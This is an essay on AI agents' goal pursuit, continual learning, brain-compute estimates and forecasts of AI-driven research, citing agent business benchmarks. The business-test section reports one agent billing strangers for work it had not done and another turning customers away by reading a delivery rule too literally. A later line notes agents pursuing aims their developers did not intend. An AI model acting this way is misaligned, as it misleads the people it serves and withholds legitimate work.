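Running a business is a different test of persistence, because nobody divides the work into tasks. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a simulation in which an agent runs a vending machine for a year, ordering stock, setting prices and dealing with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. In early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $8,017, ahead of Gemini 3 with $5,478 and GPT-5.2 with $3,591, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. Claude's total was about an eighth of the $63,000 that Andon Labs, which built the simulation, estimates a strong human strategy would earn by the end of the year. That estimate does not come from a person playing.

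Agents have done worse at running real businesses. Andon Labs put a Gemini agent in charge of a café in Stockholm, with people making the coffee. The agent arranged electricity, permits and staff competently. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that it then bought 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. In its first weeks the café sold $5,700 worth of food and drink, while the agent spent more than $16,000. An Andon Labs employee said the agent forgot its earlier orders once they dropped out of its context window. Better notes might have prevented that, so at least some of the agent's apparent weakness at pursuing goals came from poor memory.

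Forgetting doesn't explain the results of Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026). Seven models each got $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours, none had earned anything. One had billed strangers for work it hadn't done. Almost all of them chose to sleep most of the time, in one case for over 40 hours without a break.

In the newest test, which began on November 30, 2026, three models each started five businesses, with $1,000 per business and 77 hours to make a profit. All fifteen businesses lost money, according to Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*.

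| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

Astra came first by doing little. It spent little on advertising and turned away customers because it took a rule about delivery times too literally. Fable found real customers for building-permit reports and same-day funeral programmes, but spent more on advertising than those customers brought in. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) also reports that 1.7% of the people who clicked on Fable's advertisements bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people.

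No people took part in the test, and I doubt that many would make a profit from a new company in just over three days. Doing nothing may have been the sensible way to maximise profit. The agents kept their systems running for the whole period but made poor decisions about what to do with them, so the test is better evidence about judgement than about stamina. On long tasks, the gap has narrowed quickly where the agent has a specification to meet and a way to check its work, but much less where it must keep deciding what the work is.

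### Sutton's objection

Rich Sutton thinks LLMs have no goals in the sense that matters for intelligence. In an interview with Patel in September 2025, he argued that an LLM learns what a person would say rather than what to do. He follows John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, in treating intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. He doesn't count predicting the next token as a goal because a prediction doesn't change anything in the world.

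He also objected that text shows what people did but usually not whether it was the right thing to do, so an LLM has no standard for correcting itself. His other complaint was that a model in use, unlike an animal, doesn't learn from unexpected events.

Earlier that year, Sutton and David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, had set out an alternative in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They expect progress from human data to run out, and agents to learn mostly from data they generate by acting. Such an agent would have one long stream of experience instead of many short conversations. It would act and observe through more than text, and it might reason in ways no person does. Its rewards would depend on the results of its actions. If a person instead rates plans by reading them, the agent is rewarded only for plans that look good to that person, so it never learns that an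 odd-looking plan works better.

One of their examples is a health assistant that follows a user for months. Its reward combines heart rate, sleep and steps, and the user's reports correct how these are weighted. Another is AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for formal mathematics, which started with about 100,000 human-written proofs and then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs.

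AlphaProof was built around a pretrained language model, so it is also evidence against Sutton's view. Reinforcement learning already trains LLMs towards goals. For example, a model can learn to program by running its code and being rewarded when the tests pass, and it may find solutions that appear nowhere in its training text. Sutton's description fits pretraining well, but not the later training behind most recent gains.

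He still has an answer, which depends on the difference between a learned agent and a learning agent. *Agentic Large Language Models* defines agents as systems that act, observe the effects and use that feedback to adapt how they act. Write $h_t$ for everything in the agent's context at step $t$ and $\theta$ for its weights. A learned agent chooses each action from

$$a_t \sim \pi_{\theta}(a \mid h_t),$$

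where $\theta$ stopped changing when training ended. In a learning agent, $\theta$ also changes with each new experience. A released LLM had its formative experiences in training, often in simulated offices and code repositories, and its users get the finished result.

The results on ARC-AGI-3 weaken this answer for short periods. Those agents met unfamiliar rules, made mistakes, and corrected them within one game, using only $h_t$. Anyone watching would say they learned from experience. Sutton's point still holds over months and years, when the experience no longer fits in the context and what the agent learns on the job has to be stored somewhere else.

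### Where the goals come from

People, like LLMs, don't choose their goals from nothing. Evolution supplied the reward functions behind hunger, curiosity and the wish for approval, and culture adds more. People are good at turning a vague aim into a specific project, noticing when the project no longer serves the aim, and then dropping it. Researchers can test an LLM on these skills without settling whether it wants anything.

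So far models do badly on open-ended tasks. In one task from METR's November update, models had to design new evaluations of AI. METR's researchers scored these and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said he wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, and that much more work is needed to understand why. But in the earlier experiment where models chose what to practise, not every model did badly.

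ARC-AGI-3 doesn't contradict these results. Its players had to discover a goal that the designers had already set, whereas someone planning a research programme has to decide which of many possible goals is worth a year of work. The ARC Prize team seems to recognise this limitation, since Faisal reports that its next test, due in early 2027, will require new ideas.

Agents in several 2026 tests pursued aims that their developers had not intended, so skill at pursuing goals doesn't guarantee good judgement about which goals to pursue. For much ordinary work, this is a reason to let people choose the goals. A company that wants its invoices sent doesn't benefit from an assistant that pursues other goals.

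This lack matters more in research and in running a company, where reinforcement learning has trouble helping. If a program can check an answer in a minute, a model can make 10,000 attempts one after another in a week, and far more in parallel. But it may take two years to find out whether a research direction was a good one, and even then people often disagree. Developers could train models to imitate the choices of good scientists, or to predict which projects other experts will admire, but that would again reward what looks good to people before the results are known, the limit that Silver and Sutton wanted to escape.

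## Estimating how much room for progress the differences leave

Nobody knows who or what will find a way for machines to learn as people do. But the brain gives some idea of how much computation such a method would need, and we can compare that amount with what AI companies already use.

### A lifetime of computation

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways of estimating the computing power needed. One counts the operations needed to model neurons and synapses closely enough to reproduce what people can do. Another starts from a part of the brain that computers can already imitate, such as the retina, and scales up. A third uses the brain's energy supply and the laws of physics to set an upper limit. Carlsmith gave most weight to the first method, which suggested that between $10^{13}$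 and $10^{17}$ operations a second would be enough. He thought $10^{15}$ was more likely than not to be enough, and saw less than a 10% chance that more than $10^{21}$ would be needed.

A billion seconds is about 32 years. At Carlsmith's central figure, a brain gets through

$$10^{15}\times10^{9}=10^{24}\ \text{operations}$$

in that time. AI companies now use more than this on a single model. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than $10^{26}$ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). That total includes reinforcement learning, and many of the models took considerably less, as backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes. Nesov replied there that the largest models probably took more. He supposes about $3\times10^{26}$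 for Claude Fable 5.0.

| Operations per second to match a brain | Total for 32 years | Lifetimes in $10^{26}$ operations |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{13}$ | $10^{22}$ | 10,000 |
| $10^{15}$ | $10^{24}$ | 100 |
| $10^{17}$ | $10^{26}$ | 1 |
| $10^{21}$ | $10^{30}$ | 1/10,000 |

In a comment on an essay by Patel (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt put a human lifetime at perhaps $3\times10^{23}$ operations, roughly what a brain does while awake up to age 18. He wrote that if a machine could learn from as little experience as the best human learners, with about as much computation as a brain, existing computers would almost immediately be enough for vastly superhuman AI.

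The conclusion holds across most of Carlsmith's range. What carries the weight is the "if", which contains two conditions. If a learner needs $s$ seconds of experience and performs $r$ operations for each of them, the total is

$$C = s\,r.$$

A computing budget of $10^{26}$ would let a machine learn from a hundred times as much experience as a person does while computing at the brain's rate, or from the same amount of experience at a hundred times that rate. A method that needed less experience but used a million times as much computation as the brain on each second of it would far exceed that budget. Greenblatt expects that when AI systems first take over AI research, they will still need more examples than people do, or more computation for each example.

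Carlsmith's figure also applies only "given the right software, which may be very hard to create". It covers what a brain does while working and learning, but not the long evolutionary process that produced a brain that learns well. It also assumes that the computer has enough memory and moves data fast enough to keep its processors busy.

Some LLMs have been trained with about as much computation as the central estimate for a human lifetime, but they don't learn anything like people do. Training Chinchilla took about $6\times10^{23}$ operations in 2022, and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 took about $7\times10^{23}$. Computing power alone is therefore not enough to produce humanlike learning, and the calculation does not show when somebody will discover a better method. But it suggests that once somebody does, they may not have to wait for better computers.

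### More computation for each word

A brain may learn from few words partly because it does so much computation per word. Over 18 years it performs nearly $6\times10^{23}$ operations on the central estimate, or about $3\times10^{15}$ for each of the 200 million words a person hears and reads. Training the small Llama model took about $6\times10^{10}$ operations per word, over 40,000 times less. The comparison is rough because most of the brain's work goes into seeing, moving and other tasks besides language.

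The best result in Slowrun, the contest to learn from 100 million tokens, came from a network with 1.8 billion parameters that made 960 passes over its text. This took only about $10^{13}$ operations per token, some 200 times fewer than the brain performs. Developers therefore have plenty of room to compute more for each word, but making the extra computation useful is difficult, since the benefit of more passes had nearly levelled off by 960.

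One can estimate what human data efficiency would cost if engineers simply pushed such methods further. Slowrun's 12.9-fold gain in data efficiency took at least 74 times as much training as an ordinary model with the same loss. If the cost kept rising at that rate, learning from $1/k$ of the data would multiply the computation by

$$k^{\log 74/\log 12.9}\approx k^{1.7}.$$

Closing the ten-thousandfold gap in language this way would take about 5 million times as much compute. At the recent growth rate of fourfold a year, compute would take 11 years to increase that much, and the poor return on the extra passes suggests that the amount needed would be much higher. Today's methods don't meet Greenblatt's conditions, so his argument depends on a better method.

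### Learning on the job

Patel thinks the most important missing ability is learning on the job. In a June 2025 essay, he compared correcting an LLM to teaching the saxophone by letting each student make one attempt, then sending them away and giving the next student written notes on the mistakes. Nobody would learn to play this way, however good the notes became. He guessed that if AI progress had stopped when he wrote the essay, fewer than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear.

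In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) describes a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist's work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher answered that image classification is a textbook problem and that training a model for it would be easy. Patel argues that a laboratory has hundreds of such small tasks, which differ from those of the laboratory next door, and that building a training program for each one would not be worthwhile, whereas a new human employee picks them up from a few remarks.

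The same weakness makes Patel optimistic about the longer term. Copies of a model could do different jobs and then merge what they had learned, which people can't do. One AI would in effect learn every job at once, and Patel thinks it might become superintelligent without further advances in algorithms. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, suggested to him that specialised agents might do different jobs and regularly send what they learn back to a central model, which would train on all of it.

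A simple calculation shows how much pooling could add, and where it would stop helping. Suppose a particular problem comes up once in 10,000 years of consulting work. A person with a 40-year career has a 0.4% chance of ever meeting it. A thousand copies that work for one year have a chance of

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{1{,}000}\approx 9.5\%,$$

and a million copies would meet about a hundred cases. After the first few dozen cases, the rest would teach the model little. Patel expects diminishing returns like these, perhaps following a power law in the number of copies. He also doubts that the first company to make progress would run away with the market, because rivals have quickly copied earlier advances.

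Cursor's autocomplete already learns one narrow skill from all its users. Learning whole jobs this way would be harder, since lessons from different clients may conflict, and clients may not want a shared model to learn from their work. Greenblatt adds that the jump Patel describes might not be rapid if learning from few examples takes a lot of computation.

Greenblatt also thinks Patel overstates how different the two kinds of learning are. People notice that something went well or badly and adjust, and reinforcement learning could work the same way, using a colleague's remarks or the model's own judgement as the score. Current models judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each correction, but Greenblatt sees these as differences of degree that are already shrinking. For Patel's podcast tasks, he suspects that ordinary fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would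 be enough and that companies haven't made it easy to use. In 2025 he also believed that something other than a lack of on-the-job learning held models back on most useful tasks.

### Scaling what already works

Transformer quotes Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, calling continual learning "the ultimate algorithmic nerd snipe", a problem so interesting that it distracts researchers from more useful work. He expects scaling present systems to produce "something indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free". Amodei said in August 2025 that Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning is "not as difficult as it seems".

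Lambert's best evidence is that present methods keep improving. In November 2026 OpenAI published how well 13 of its models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, predicted text from its own codebase before any reinforcement learning. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, regards training better predictors as the source of models' intelligence and most other techniques as ways to harness it.

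A model can also improve without getting better at predicting text. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than the company's reasoning model o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models.

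These results show that LLMs still had plenty of room to improve in 2026, even though their weights stayed fixed after release. However, capability gains didn't speed up as much as the fall in OpenAI's loss. The results also don't test Lambert's claim that scaling will produce human-like learning, because neither pretraining loss nor Anthropic's index measures whether a model gets better at a job by doing it. The closest tests measure memory and learning from documents, and in these areas current models do useful things but remain far from matching a good human assistant after six months.

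Lambert could still be right in a weaker sense. If a model reads a client's whole archive at the start of each task and reasons well about it, the client may not care that the model's weights never change. This approach would work better for accounting than for playing the saxophone.

### A missing method, near or far

Byrnes and Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, both think LLMs lack something fundamental, but they disagree about what this implies. Byrnes expects somebody to find a much better method, and guesses that AI as capable and fast as a person could run on "one consumer gaming GPU", the graphics chip in a home computer. He thinks one such chip could also train it from scratch. Bouchard infers that AGI is still far off, because nobody knows how to close the gap.

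Byrnes relies mainly on his own view of what the brain computes, and less on the gap in data. One can check what his guess requires. A gaming chip performs roughly $10^{14}$ operations a second. On Carlsmith's central estimate, a single chip would take

$$\frac{10^{24}}{10^{14}}=10^{10}\ \text{seconds},$$

or over 300 years, to repeat a 32-year life. Byrnes therefore needs the brain's useful work to be in the lower part of Carlsmith's range, or the machine to learn from much less experience than a person. Memory is a tighter limit. A gaming chip with 32 gigabytes could hold only about one byte for every 3,000 synapses, so most synapses would have to be redundant for intelligence.

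That isn't absurd, given how well children can develop after losing half their brain. But no existing system comes close to what Byrnes describes. If he is right, governments couldn't control advanced AI by tracking large data centres.

Bouchard's inference has a different weakness. Not knowing how to solve a problem is a reason to be unsure when somebody will solve it, but only a weak reason to expect a long wait. In Patel's history of reasoning models, training a model on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers seems simple in hindsight, yet the first such model, o1, came two years after GPT-4, the obvious model to build on. Once the method worked, every leading developer adopted it within about a year.

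Bouchard's argument also depends on the premise that AGI requires human-like learning. A company could instead cover most paid work by training a model on each kind of task, at great expense. Whether the result counts as AGI is partly a matter of definition, but the effect on employment would be much the same.

The LessWrong essay that recalculated how much a child sees rejects both conclusions. Its author thinks most of the gap comes from comparing educated people with untrained networks, and large brains with small models. Known ingredients, such as learned simulators, replay of old experience and better training signals, would account for the rest. Most of these save data by using more computation, so the author expects advanced AI to need at least a thousand times more training than the best gaming chip could provide. The author also argues that companies could still automate many jobs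 even if models always remained a hundred times less data-efficient than people.

This account fits video games well, driving partly, and language much less well. The known methods for saving text would together narrow the gap by a factor of 10 to 100, but the gap is at least ten thousandfold. Byrnes might answer that nobody has yet combined all the ingredients in a very large model. That is true, but it makes the claim a forecast about an experiment nobody has run, and the amount of computation used for the Slowrun result shows that "more computation" could mean far more than anyone has. The warm-up on cellular automata saved both text and computation, which is a small piece of evidence for Byrnes's view.

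### Skills with little practice data

Greater data efficiency would do little for an LLM's general ability to predict text. According to the corrected Chinchilla formula, a compute-optimal model with 5 trillion parameters trains on about 75 trillion tokens, and the limited amount of text adds only 0.018 to its loss. Making the model ten thousand times more data-efficient would be like giving it ten thousand times as much text, and would remove nearly all of that 0.018. Its uncertainty about the next token would fall from the equivalent of choosing among about 6.4 equally likely tokens to choosing among about 6.3. The formula is unreliable at this size, but the gain is small mainly because the model has already trained on so much text.

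The gain would be much larger where training data is scarce. For a model trained from scratch on 100 million tokens about a specialised trade, the same formula gives a data term of 2.47. A ten-thousandfold improvement would cut it to 0.085. A pretrained model starts with knowledge from elsewhere, so its gain would be smaller, but human-like learning would still help most in such fields.

Many jobs leave few usable records, because companies keep the finished report and the final spreadsheet but rarely the failed attempts that came before them. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) calls this a problem of coverage, which is different from having too little data of a familiar kind or having poor data. Trial and error can't easily fill the gap, because a model learns nothing from a problem it never solves, so developers buy examples from experts. Millidge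 compares this to the expert systems of the 1980s, whose builders tried to write down specialists' knowledge as rules. Developers now collect worked examples instead, but still one skill at a time.

With today's methods, automating the whole economy could require millions of recorded attempts at every job, which might take years or decades to collect. Forethought accepts this but expects AI companies to avoid the problem by automating AI research first. Once the automated researchers had found a learning method that needs no more practice than a person does, a few months of messy data from each job would be enough.

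A method developed on virtual tasks might fail in the real world. Forethought replies that learning algorithms transfer well, even though trained networks transfer badly. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's algorithm worked for both. The transformer was designed for text and is now also used for images, sound and robots. This is a good reply if the automated researchers find such an algorithm, so the argument again depends on whether they can.

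### Automating AI research first

Patel finds the plan very implausible. People have tried to work out how learning works for most of a century, and he doesn't see how a system without a child's ability to learn would succeed. He also thinks the companies' behaviour shows that they don't believe in the plan. An automated researcher wouldn't need to make PowerPoint slides, so companies that expected to have one soon would hardly pay to train that skill into their models. But making slides earns money now, which helps fund the research, so a company that believed in the plan might still train its models to do it.

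Researchers can also design a machine with an ability they lack. The engineers who built the best chess programs couldn't play as well as their programs. Current models are even rather well suited to small experiments on data efficiency. A Slowrun entry can be quick and cheap to run, and a program can score it, so models could try thousands of ideas.

But results from small experiments don't always carry over to large models. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) imagines a design that makes training 1.1 times more efficient at $10^{20}$ operations and 4 times more efficient at $10^{25}$. Automated researchers with small budgets might discard such a design. In September 2026, Forethought wrote that such dependence on scale could very plausibly prevent research from accelerating by itself. In November, Davidson concluded that the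 effect was probably small, given how he guesses companies measure their progress, and asked them to publish data that would settle the question.

So far, AI has sped up coding much more than research as a whole. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's code by May 2026, but that a gap remains between today's AI and a system that could design its own successor. The most senior employees decide which problems are worth working on. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) estimates that AI made engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times faster, but overall AI progress only about 1.15 to 1.2 times faster.

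These two estimates fit together if engineering is only part of what limits progress. Suppose it accounts for a share $f$ of the time that research takes, and AI speeds up nothing else. The overall speed-up is then

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/1.6}.$$

A result of 1.15 to 1.2 implies that $f$ is about 35% to 44%. Even if engineering were instant, progress would be only 1.5 to 1.8 times faster, unless AI also improved the choice of experiments or reduced the time and computation they take. Forethought's milestone for the start of an "intelligence explosion" is much further off. At that point, a company's AIs alone would produce as much research as its people alone, and both together would produce perhaps ten times as much as the people alone.

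If AI reaches that milestone, its need for data could still slow it down. LLMs understand the transformer thanks to many human tutorials, code and discussions, and a replacement invented by AI would come with none of these. Forethought calls the extra work needed to make up for the missing material a "paradigm tax". Better training data would also become harder to obtain once models surpassed the experts who now supply it.

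Forethought argues that these costs would delay an acceleration without preventing it. Suppose the first major advance takes a year and each later one takes 70% as long as the one before. The whole series would take

$$1+0.7+0.7^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-0.7}\approx 3.3\ \text{years}.$$

If missing data made every step take 1.5 times as long, the total would be five years, and each step would still be shorter than the last. This assumes that the factor of 1.5 stays constant. If every new method were further from anything people had written about, and the factor grew by half with each step, each step would take $0.7\times1.5=1.05$ times as long as the one before, so progress would slow down. Forethought expects the delay from missing data to disappear once models can learn a new idea from a short description, which would again require better sample efficiency.

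### Discoveries made without human-like learning

In 2026, LLMs proved major open results in mathematics even though they still didn't learn the way people do. Willison reports that Anthropic also credited Claude Fable 5.2 with solving two open problems in black hole physics.

These proofs rule out the strongest version of the argument from the brain, that a system must learn as people do before it can do intellectual work of the highest standard. They also weaken Bouchard's case, because a reader in 2024 who expected little from LLMs until somebody closed the gap would not have predicted them. Lambert's view predicted them better, since nobody had to replace the LLM with something new.

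But mathematics suits LLMs unusually well. Nearly everything a mathematician needs to know is in print, so a model can learn it in training, even if inefficiently. Programs can check many proofs, so the model can practice endlessly, and a wrong attempt wastes only computation. Proving a theorem also doesn't require knowing how a particular office works. Most jobs lack at least some of these advantages. The models that proved theorems in 2026 also ran fifteen small businesses, all of which lost money.

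Patel admits that similar surprises have changed his definition of AGI. If he had seen Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. General understanding, learning from a few examples and reasoning each looked like the last obstacle, but none was. He predicts that by 2030 companies will have made great progress on continual learning and will earn hundreds of billions of dollars, but will find that something else is still missing. Given that record, a list of five gaps between people and LLMs is probably incomplete.

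### How the forecasts have fared

The clearest forecast that has come due is from Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, who predicted that in 2026 "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way". With less than four weeks of the year left, no company has shown a system that learns continually as well as a human employee does. Google's sleep method is a step in that direction, but researchers tested it only on small models and short tasks. Douglas's wording is vague enough that he could reply that Anthropic may have something better in private, or that good notes and long context windows are satisfying enough. Amodei's remark included no date, so nobody can score it.

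The table lists forecasts about learning and long tasks. The two bets and the AI 2027 forecast are estimates of when the chance of the predicted outcome would reach 50%.

| Forecast | Due | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Douglas: continual learning solved satisfactorily | 2026 | not met in public |
| Patel: a company releases something it calls continual learning | 2026 | partly met, by research methods and better memory products |
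| Patel: AI does a small business's taxes from start to finish | 2028 | open |
| A co-author of AI 2027: flexible learning during use | end of 2028 | open |
| Patel: more demand for human software engineers than in 2026 | 2028 | open |
| Patel: AI learns any white-collar job as well as a person | 2032 | open |

Patel wrote in June 2025 that models would not be able to handle an involved week-long project on a computer in 2026 or 2027. That forecast now looks less likely to hold, because recent models can already finish some software tasks that take a person about a week, although these are tidier than chasing receipts and emailing suppliers. A co-author of AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025, expects faster progress than Patel on continual learning because automated programmers would speed up research. The estimated 1.15-fold to 1.2-fold gain in AI progress is a small start on that speedup.

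Pessimistic forecasts have also fit the evidence poorly. Patel's December 2025 essay cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that reinforcement learning would need about a million times more computation to match the improvement from one GPT generation to the next. If most Claude models of 2026 took less than $10^{26}$ operations in total, a millionfold increase would have had to start below $10^{20}$, less than a five-thousandth of what Chinchilla used. Companies therefore can't have obtained the year's gains through such an increase. Either the gains were smaller than a generation or, more plausibly, better methods and data produced more improvement per operation.

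This also affects Patel's expectation for the 2030s. He argues that AI has advanced mainly because training computation grew more than fourfold a year, that this can't continue past 2030, and that the chance of reaching AGI in any given year will then fall sharply. But Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, says much of the recent progress came from better algorithms. He says progress could speed up as AI does more of the research, even if training runs hardly grow. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he still considers computing power an important foundation for AI research. Researchers need it to test new algorithms, so a chip shortage could slow progress even if training a single model no longer required many more chips.
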